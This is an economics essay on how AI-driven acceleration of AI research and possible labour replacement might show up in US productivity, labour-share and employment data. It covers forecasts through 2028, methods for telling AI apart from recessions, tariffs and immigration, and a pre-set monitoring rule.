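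Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through greater computing power and through better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally,

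rate of improvement in methods = (research labor)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

Assuming exponents of 0.5, tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, which she raises to roughly 10 because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The match is only suggestive because the exponents are assumed.

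GDP would hardly register faster research inside companies at first. National accounts value the research a company does for itself at cost, because nobody sells it. If researchers became ten times as fast and the company spent the same amount on research, measured output wouldn't change until the company sold something better as a result.

OpenAI's figures show the same trend as METR's but measure something narrower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers the tasks its researchers hand over to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so the agents themselves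 may have improved less than these figures suggest. The agents' ability is also uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. In September, OpenAI had cautioned in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because research has many bottlenecks.

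The warning came late even for people with access to the best data. The faster pace at Anthropic began around October 2025, about 13 months before METR published its estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July, although the company's August report had not concluded this.

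Public data can show some acceleration too. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted several curves to four measures of AI's abilities and compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, an interpretation that the unreleased models rule out.

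### The two-year lag and forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best researchers in the world. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster at the time, gave even odds of such a system before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

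Lifland and colleagues start from METR's result, which implies that AI alone has multiplied progress by about 1.7 if 80 percent of the additional pace comes from AI. In August, they had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model. Their extrapolation from the quality of AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and their extrapolation from the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

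The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company. The forecast could also move back, since it moved this far in only three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. The new forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may not hold, since AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement.

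If the forecast is roughly right, a two-year detection lag is too long. If AI raised productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points from mid-2027, a model with that lag would detect the change in mid-2029. That is a year and a half after the end of the period in which the group sees a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can do all office work. A bigger jump would take less time to detect, but only after companies had started using the AI. Because adoption takes time, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* treats the rise in AI's abilities and the rise in its economic impact as separate events.

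### The case for slow change

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the cost it saves there. About 20 percent of work, weighted by pay, was exposed to AI, and companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within a decade, or 4.6 percent of all work. AI would save 27 percent of labor costs in those tasks, equivalent to 14.4 percent of their total cost:

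0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Even the original estimate amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Using the earlier formula for break tests, confirming a change that small would take more than 2,000 years.

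These inputs now look too low. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, and AI has since become much cheaper and more capable. American workers report that AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If labor is 55 percent of costs, that cuts costs by 0.8 to 1.2 percent, which already exceeds Acemoglu's estimate for the whole decade. But workers may overstate the time saved or spend it on things that add nothing to output.

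Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. With an elasticity of substitution s between tasks below 1, making a fraction x of the economy's work unlimited and free multiplies output by

(1 − x)^(−1/(1 − s))

With s at 0.5 and x at 20 percent, making the tasks free raises output by 56 percent, while making them ten times as productive raises it by 34 percent. Further progress in those tasks adds little, because the other 80 percent of the work limits output.

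This is a strong argument against unlimited growth from partial automation. It is weaker for the next few years, since a 56 percent gain spread over four years would add about 12 points a year to growth. The limit also rises as AI takes over more work, and if half of all tasks were free, output would quadruple. AI research may already have gained a lot despite a bottleneck. If Cotra is right, a tenfold speed-up of researchers has doubled the rate of progress, and it would have done more if computing power were not limited.

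Slow diffusion is perhaps the best reason to expect little change in the indicators through 2028. Electricity did not raise productivity growth in American manufacturing until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power station opened. Brault and colleagues cite a study of American manufacturers whose productivity fell at first when they adopted AI, consistent with the J-curve. Early adopters also tend to be large, technically skilled firms, so their results may not apply to other firms. However, AI could spread faster than electricity did because it is mostly software, which can reach every office with an internet connection at almost no cost.

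Workers' use of AI so far suggests an effect between the extremes. If use rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of hours over about a year and a half, and each hour of use saved 0.36 hours, AI would have added about half a point a year to productivity growth. This estimate assumes workers used the saved time productively, and it leaves out agents that work unattended. It falls within the range Brault and colleagues cite for the G7 countries over the next decade, 0.15 to 1.30 points a year. A break test would need decades to confirm a rise that small.

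### What to expect through the third quarter of 2028

The next eight quarters run from the fourth quarter of 2026 through the third quarter of 2028. The figures below roughly translate each view into American data, but the people who hold these views did not propose them. The middle column applies only if a gradual takeoff is about to begin, because Christiano's argument is about the order of events, not their dates.

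| | Slow diffusion | Gradual takeoff, starting now | Abrupt takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | Returns toward its old rate | Stays high or rises | Rises sharply |
| AI companies' revenue | Growth slows markedly | Keeps multiplying | May stay modest if companies keep their best models to themselves |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Gap levels off | Gap widens and spreads to older workers | No clear prediction |
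| Labor productivity growth, % a year | 1.5 to 2.5 | Above 3 and rising | 1.5 to 2.5 until very late |
| Labor share, excluding taxes | Flat, or falls up to 0.4 points a year | Falls about a point a year | Little change until very late |
| GDP growth, % a year | About 2 | Above 4 by mid-2028 | About 2 until very late |

Quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its average over eight quarters has a standard error of about 0.8 points. That is precise enough to distinguish 4 percent growth from 2 percent, but not 3 percent from 2 percent. Growth near 2 percent through 2028 would therefore be good evidence against a rapid, visible acceleration in those years.

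Economic figures would look ordinary for most of the period under either slow diffusion or an abrupt takeoff. Only the pace of AI research and, less reliably, AI companies' revenue would distinguish the two. If METR repeated its assessment in 2027 and found that progress had returned to its old rate, the case for slow change would become much stronger. But METR could make its first estimate only because Anthropic opened its records, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

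## Telling AI apart from recessions, trade shocks and policy

A test for a structural break can show when a series changed, but not why. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) notes that a credit crunch can affect every company's share returns, an oil shock every country's output, and a tax change every firm's incentive to invest. AI could also shift many series at once, so to attribute a break to AI, an analyst needs evidence that would be unlikely if one of these other events had caused it.

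### The expected signs

The table shows which way six series should move under each of six possible causes. The labor share is the official one, without the correction for tariffs. The last column compares employment in AI-exposed jobs, mainly of young workers, with employment in other jobs.

| Cause | Productivity | Labor share | Hours | Real pay | Real interest rates | Exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
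| Recession | Unclear | Up, weakly | Down | Unclear | Down | Unclear, up in 2020 |
| Tariff rise | Down | Down | Down | Down | Flat, then slightly down | Unclear |
| Tighter money | Down | Up | Down | Down | Up | Down, disputed |
| Lower immigration | Up slightly | Unclear | Down | Up | Down slightly | Unclear |
| AI investment boom | Up | Up in past data | Probably up | Up | Up | Unclear |
| AI replacing labor | Up | Down | Down | Unclear | Unclear | Down |

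The labor share tends to rise in recessions, as Cantore, Ferroni and León-Ledesma (2021) found in *The Missing Link*, a study of five economies. The pattern is weak in the United States, where the confidence interval for the correlation between the labor share and output runs from −0.29 to 0.04. Productivity could rise or fall in a recession, because some firms keep idle staff while others lay off their least productive workers. *Sharpening Identification in Large Structural VARs Using Narrative Restrictions* (2025), which sorts movements in economic data into ten kinds of shock, assumes that weaker demand lowers GDP but makes no assumption about its effect on productivity. Average pay is also unreliable. It jumped in 2020 when low-paid workers dropped out of the average.

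*The Macroeconomic Effects of Tariffs* (den Besten and Kanzig, 2026) uses American data from 1866 to 2024. It finds that after the average tariff on dutiable imports rose by one percentage point, GDP fell by as much as 0.9 percent and the real pay of production workers also fell. Real short-term interest rates hardly moved at first and then dipped. This fall in GDP is near the top of the range that economic models predict, so its direction is more reliable than its size. *The Macroeconomy After Tariffs* (Furceri, Hannan and colleagues, 2022) finds lower output per worker and higher unemployment after tariff increases in a sample of 151 countries. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, points out that tariffs also lower the official labor share, because tariff revenue counts as nonlabor income.

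Tighter monetary policy raised the labor share and lowered real wages in all five economies that Cantore and colleagues studied. The labor share is real pay divided by productivity, so productivity must have fallen by more than pay. An earlier version of the paper (Cantore, Ferroni and León-Ledesma, 2018) reported a fall in productivity. *How Large are Monetary Policy Effects?* (2026) assumes that output and real wages fall and interest rates rise. The entry for exposed jobs comes from Frank and colleagues' disputed evidence on the Federal Reserve's rate increases.

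*Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a larger labor supply raises GDP and employment but lowers wages. The immigration row shows the opposite effects, for a smaller labor supply. Its entries for productivity and interest rates follow from simple theory. With fewer workers, each has more equipment, and each machine earns less.

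One explanation for the record-low labor share, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, is that lower immigration slows the growth of the workforce and therefore of total pay. Output also grows more slowly, so the labor share can rise or fall. In the production function from the first section, with a capital share of 40 percent, a workforce 1 percent smaller raises the labor share by about 0.06 points if the elasticity is 0.8 and lowers it by about 0.05 points if the elasticity is 1.25.

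An investment boom should raise GDP, wages and profits if it resembles what Bergholt and colleagues call capital-augmenting technology. An earlier paper, *The decline of the labor share* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei Faccioli, 2019), found that cheaper investment goods had raised the American labor share, which suggests that capital and labor are complements. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the data-center boom has made some equipment, such as memory chips, more expensive. Brault and colleagues expect demand for chips, power and data centers to push up inflation in the short run, which would tend to keep interest rates high.

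For AI that replaces labor, the table follows the 2026 paper's assumptions about automation, except on wages. Bergholt and colleagues assume that automation lowers wages, but average wages rise in all three of Korinek and colleagues' AI scenarios. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), a smaller labor share lowers wages directly, but the higher output that comes with it can raise them by more. A rise in productivity is a safer prediction than a rise in output. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models a case where output per paid hour rises although output falls. If output fell 2 percent and hours fell 5 percent, productivity would rise by about 3 percent.

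### Causes that look alike

A tariff rise is easy to mistake for a recession. *What Is a Tariff Shock?* (Barnichon and Singh, 2025) found that higher tariffs raise unemployment and lower inflation, as a fall in demand would. One reason may be that other countries retaliate. Since the Second World War, they have raised their own tariffs significantly after American increases, which hurts American exports, according to a Cato Institute summary of den Besten's research.

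Lower immigration resembles AI that replaces labor, since both reduce hours worked and raise productivity. If AI also raises pay, the clearest difference is unemployment, which should fall when lower immigration makes workers scarce and rise when AI replaces them.

Rising market power and offshoring, which are missing from the table, are even harder to distinguish from AI. Like automation, rising market power lowers wages, employment and the labor share and raises profits; only GDP moves in the opposite direction. Offshoring moves every series in Bergholt and colleagues' basic model in the same direction as automation. To separate the two, the 2026 paper divides automation's share of patents by the import share, and assumes that automation raises this ratio and globalization lowers it. This assumption could fail for AI because the United States imports so many of its servers. Those imports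 have grown by roughly 1.3 percent of GDP since 2023. Higher imports lower the ratio, so the method could attribute some of AI's effects to trade.

The American data for 2026 don't fit any single row. Productivity and pay are rising, the official labor share is falling, hours were barely growing in the second quarter, and real yields are high. An investment boom combined with higher tariffs, lower immigration and more expensive oil could explain all of this. The weak employment of young workers in exposed jobs is harder to explain without AI, but remote work and a poor market for graduates are other possible causes.

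Brault and colleagues suggest further signs of structural change rather than a recession: unemployment that lasts a long time or is concentrated in certain occupations, and many vacancies alongside high unemployment. They also expect more people to leave or lose jobs in AI-exposed industries while hiring stays strong elsewhere. But in the payroll data, young workers in exposed jobs are losing ground through reduced hiring, without more departures. An analyst relying on departures could therefore mistake the main evidence of AI's effects for ordinary cyclical weakness.

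### Comparing groups by exposure

Comparisons by AI exposure can rule out causes that affect everyone equally. In their simplest form, they estimate

change in employment of group i = common change + β × exposure of group i + error

The groups can be occupations, industries or countries. The coefficient β measures the effect of AI if exposed and unexposed groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. That assumption is doubtful for American jobs, given the deterioration before ChatGPT and the spread of remote work.

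Even if the assumption holds, β measures only the difference between exposed and unexposed occupations, so it doesn't show how many jobs the economy has lost. Suppose each group has 100 workers. AI eliminates 6 exposed jobs, and because those workers spend less, 4 unexposed jobs disappear too. The gap is 2 percentage points, although the economy has lost 10 jobs. If the 6 workers instead all find work in unexposed occupations, the gap is 12 percentage points, but total employment hasn't changed.

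Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Furceri and colleagues' regression includes a separate constant for each year, which removes anything that affects all countries at once. This suits tariffs, because countries change them at different times. But AI companies often release a model in many countries on the same day, so the yearly constants would absorb much of its effect. Their industry-level regression also removes anything that affects a whole country in a given year, leaving only differences between its industries.

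The reasons some groups adopt AI before others also matter. Den Besten and Kanzig identified 35 major American tariff changes since 1840 and judged that 14 were responses to economic or fiscal conditions. They found no significant decline in output after tariff increases when they used only those 14, but a large one when they used the other 21, which had motives such as ideology. Similarly, a firm may adopt AI because it is growing quickly or because it needs to cut costs, and either would distort the comparison.

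They also tested whether earlier economic data could predict the tariff changes. They found no significant evidence of this for the 21 changes (joint p-value of 0.92) but strong evidence for the other 14 (joint p-value close to zero). A study of AI could similarly test whether earlier growth in an industry predicts how soon its firms adopt AI.

### Breaks shared by several series

If AI changed several series at the same time, testing them together would give a clearer result than testing each one alone. *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* (Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock, 1998) develops a method for estimating the date of a shared break. It shows that adding more series with the same break narrows the confidence interval for the date, while using a longer sample does not.

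Testing several series together can make a break much easier to detect. In the earlier example of a 1.5-point rise in growth with three years of new data, the Wald statistic was 2.6, well below the threshold of 3.84 that applies when the break date is known. If three series had breaks of that size and independent errors, their statistics would add up to about 7.8, which just reaches the threshold for three series. Searching for an unknown date would still raise the threshold and exclude the latest years as possible break dates.

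Related series add less information. For example, productivity, real pay and the labor share count as only two series, because any two of them determine the third if productivity and pay are adjusted with the same price index.

The method assumes that the series change together, but AI would probably affect hiring years before productivity. A test that imposes one date could then miss both changes or choose a date between them. The estimated date may also differ from the date of its cause. In *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets*, Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine looked for common breaks in financial series from countries that had opened their stock markets to foreigners. The estimated breaks usually came later than the official reforms. A break years after the release of ChatGPT could likewise be an effect of AI, so timing is weak evidence for or against AI as the cause.

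### Identifying technology shocks

Economists can also try to identify causes from how several series move together. They usually start with a vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts each series from past values of all of them. The prediction errors are mixtures of underlying shocks, such as new technology or a change in interest rates. Separating the shocks requires an assumption from outside the data.

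In 1999, Jordi Galí proposed identifying technology shocks by assuming that only technology can change labor productivity permanently. His model of productivity and hours therefore attributes any shock whose effect on productivity eventually fades to something other than technology. Galí found that hours worked in the United States fell after technology improved. Other economists, using the level of hours per person instead of its growth rate, found that hours rose.

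Assuming that only technology can change productivity permanently would help to separate AI from a temporary rise in demand, but not from other lasting changes. If remote work made the economy permanently more efficient, the method would count the gain as technology. A permanent cut in capital taxes could also raise productivity by encouraging investment. And a few years of data can't show that a recent gain is permanent, so the model has to extrapolate from how past gains developed.

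With sign restrictions, the researcher specifies which way each series should move after each kind of shock, without making assumptions about the distant future. A computer then searches for all the ways of separating the shocks that fit both the data and the signs, and there are usually many. *Large Structural VARs with Multiple Sign and Ranking Restrictions* (2025) explains that a range of possible responses remains even if the rest of the model is known exactly.

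That range can be extremely wide. Suppose the prediction errors for GDP and wages are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The data then fit equally well for any angle θ in

automation shock: GDP changes by cos θ, wages change by sin θ

If automation must raise GDP and lower wages, θ can be anything between −90 and 0 degrees. Automation's share of the unpredicted variation in GDP is cos² θ, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Adding a second shock that raises both GDP and wages doesn't narrow this range.

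More series and more assumptions help tell shocks apart. *Inference in Tightly Identified and Large-Scale Sign-Restricted SVARs* (2026) uses 35 American series and adds ranking restrictions, which specify that one series responds more strongly than another. *Sharpening Identification* imposes 139 restrictions on its ten shocks and then adds information about particular historical events. Researchers could add the release of ChatGPT in the same way, but they would have to assume what kind of shock it was, which is what they want to find out.

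Two papers by Bergholt and colleagues use sign restrictions to identify what moves the labor share. The 2019 paper, with quarterly data from 1983 to 2018, found that automation was the main cause, followed by companies' market power. In that model, only automation moves wages and labor productivity in opposite directions. The 2026 paper, with annual data from 1960 to 2023, also attributes the labor share's decline after 2000 mainly to automation, with a smaller role for globalization. But it traces most of Europe's decline between 1980 and 2000 to a larger labor supply and weaker bargaining power, so the approach doesn't always attribute a falling labor share to technology.

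The signs assumed in the 2026 paper guarantee that automation lowers the labor share, so only the size of the effect comes from the data. The signs also describe the economy about eight years after a shock, which is too late for an early warning. If AI raised average wages, as in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the model would not classify it as automation. It would probably classify it as capital-augmenting technology, which raises GDP, wages and profits together.

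### Placebo dates

A placebo test repeats an analysis on dates before AI could have had any effect. If the method finds equally large "effects" at those dates, the result for the AI era is unconvincing. If one of 39 earlier dates gives an effect at least as large as the AI-era estimate, the p-value is (1 + 1)/(39 + 1) = 0.05.

The payroll data on young workers would fail a simple version of this test, because their relative employment in exposed jobs was falling about as fast before ChatGPT's release as after it. AI may still have had an effect, since whatever caused the earlier decline may have stopped just as AI's effect began.

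Placebo tests assume that the earlier years had similar disturbances. Dates from 2010 to 2019 can't show how exposed jobs respond to a pandemic or a rapid rise in interest rates. Each date is also followed by two years of data, so the periods overlap, and forty quarterly dates provide only about five separate two-year periods.

### Updating a probability

None of these methods can prove that AI caused a change, but they can make that explanation more or less probable. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

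new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI is replacing labor / probability of the evidence if it isn't)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent probability that AI is replacing labor on a large scale, or odds of 1 to 9. The labor share then falls, and the analyst judges this 1.5 times as likely if AI is replacing labor as if it is not. The odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. Suppose instead that productivity rises, hours and the tariff-corrected labor share fall, and employment falls most in jobs exposed to AI. If this combination is 10 times as likely when AI is replacing labor as when it is not, the odds become 10 to 9, or about 53 percent.

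The ratios of 1.5 and 10 are illustrative, since nobody has enough examples of AI replacing labor to estimate them. They also depend on other events. After a large tariff increase, the official labor share would probably fall with or without AI. If the chance of a fall is 90 percent with AI and 80 percent without it, the ratio is 1.125, and a fall raises the probability only from 10 to 11 percent.

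Indicators linked by an accounting identity should count as evidence only once. An analyst who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for a falling labor share, and again for pay that lags behind productivity, would get a probability of 20 percent instead of 14.

### A monitoring rule fixed in advance

Choosing the series and thresholds before the data arrive prevents an analyst from selecting whichever indicator looks unusual. The table gives one possible rule for the United States. It would signal that AI is probably replacing labor on a large scale only if all three conditions held at the same check.

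| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Period | First quarter of 2027 to fourth quarter of 2028 |
| Checks | After four quarters and after eight, using data published within three months |
| Productivity test | Average annual growth in nonfarm business above 4.8% at the first check, or above 4.1% at the second |
| Labor share condition | At least 1 point below the fourth quarter of 2026, excluding taxes on production |
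| Exposure condition | Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of jobs falls by more than 5 points a year relative to the least exposed fifth |
| Accepted false alarm rate | 5% over both checks |
| Postponement | Skip a check if a recession ended in the previous four quarters |

The productivity thresholds assume that growth would otherwise continue at 2.5 percent, its average since 2023, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points a quarter. Each check then has a false alarm rate of about 2.5 percent. Using the slower average from 2005 to 2022 would lower the thresholds, but a pickup that began before most firms used AI might then be attributed to AI. If growth has a correlation of 0.2 from one quarter to the next, the false alarm rate for productivity could reach about 9 percent, though the other two conditions can only reduce that rate.

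The exposure condition requires a faster decline than the one that preceded ChatGPT. The recession clause guards against false alarms early in a recovery. The rule omits real pay because it adds little to the other two series, and interest rates because AI could move them either way.

Because the rule is strict enough to keep false alarms rare, it would often miss moderate changes. If productivity growth rose to 4 percent, it would pass the productivity test in at least one of the two checks only about half the time. If it rose to 6 percent, it would pass at the first check about 85 percent of the time. The other two conditions make an alarm even less likely.

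The rule should also specify what would count against AI. If productivity growth averaged less than 2.5 percent over the eight quarters, a large AI effect on productivity would be unlikely, because if growth had risen to 4 percent, an average that low would occur only about 3 percent of the time. If productivity passed its test while hours grew and the corrected labor share held steady, an investment boom would be a better explanation than AI replacing workers. If the employment gap for young workers narrowed while firms in exposed industries used more AI, that would be evidence against AI replacing beginners.
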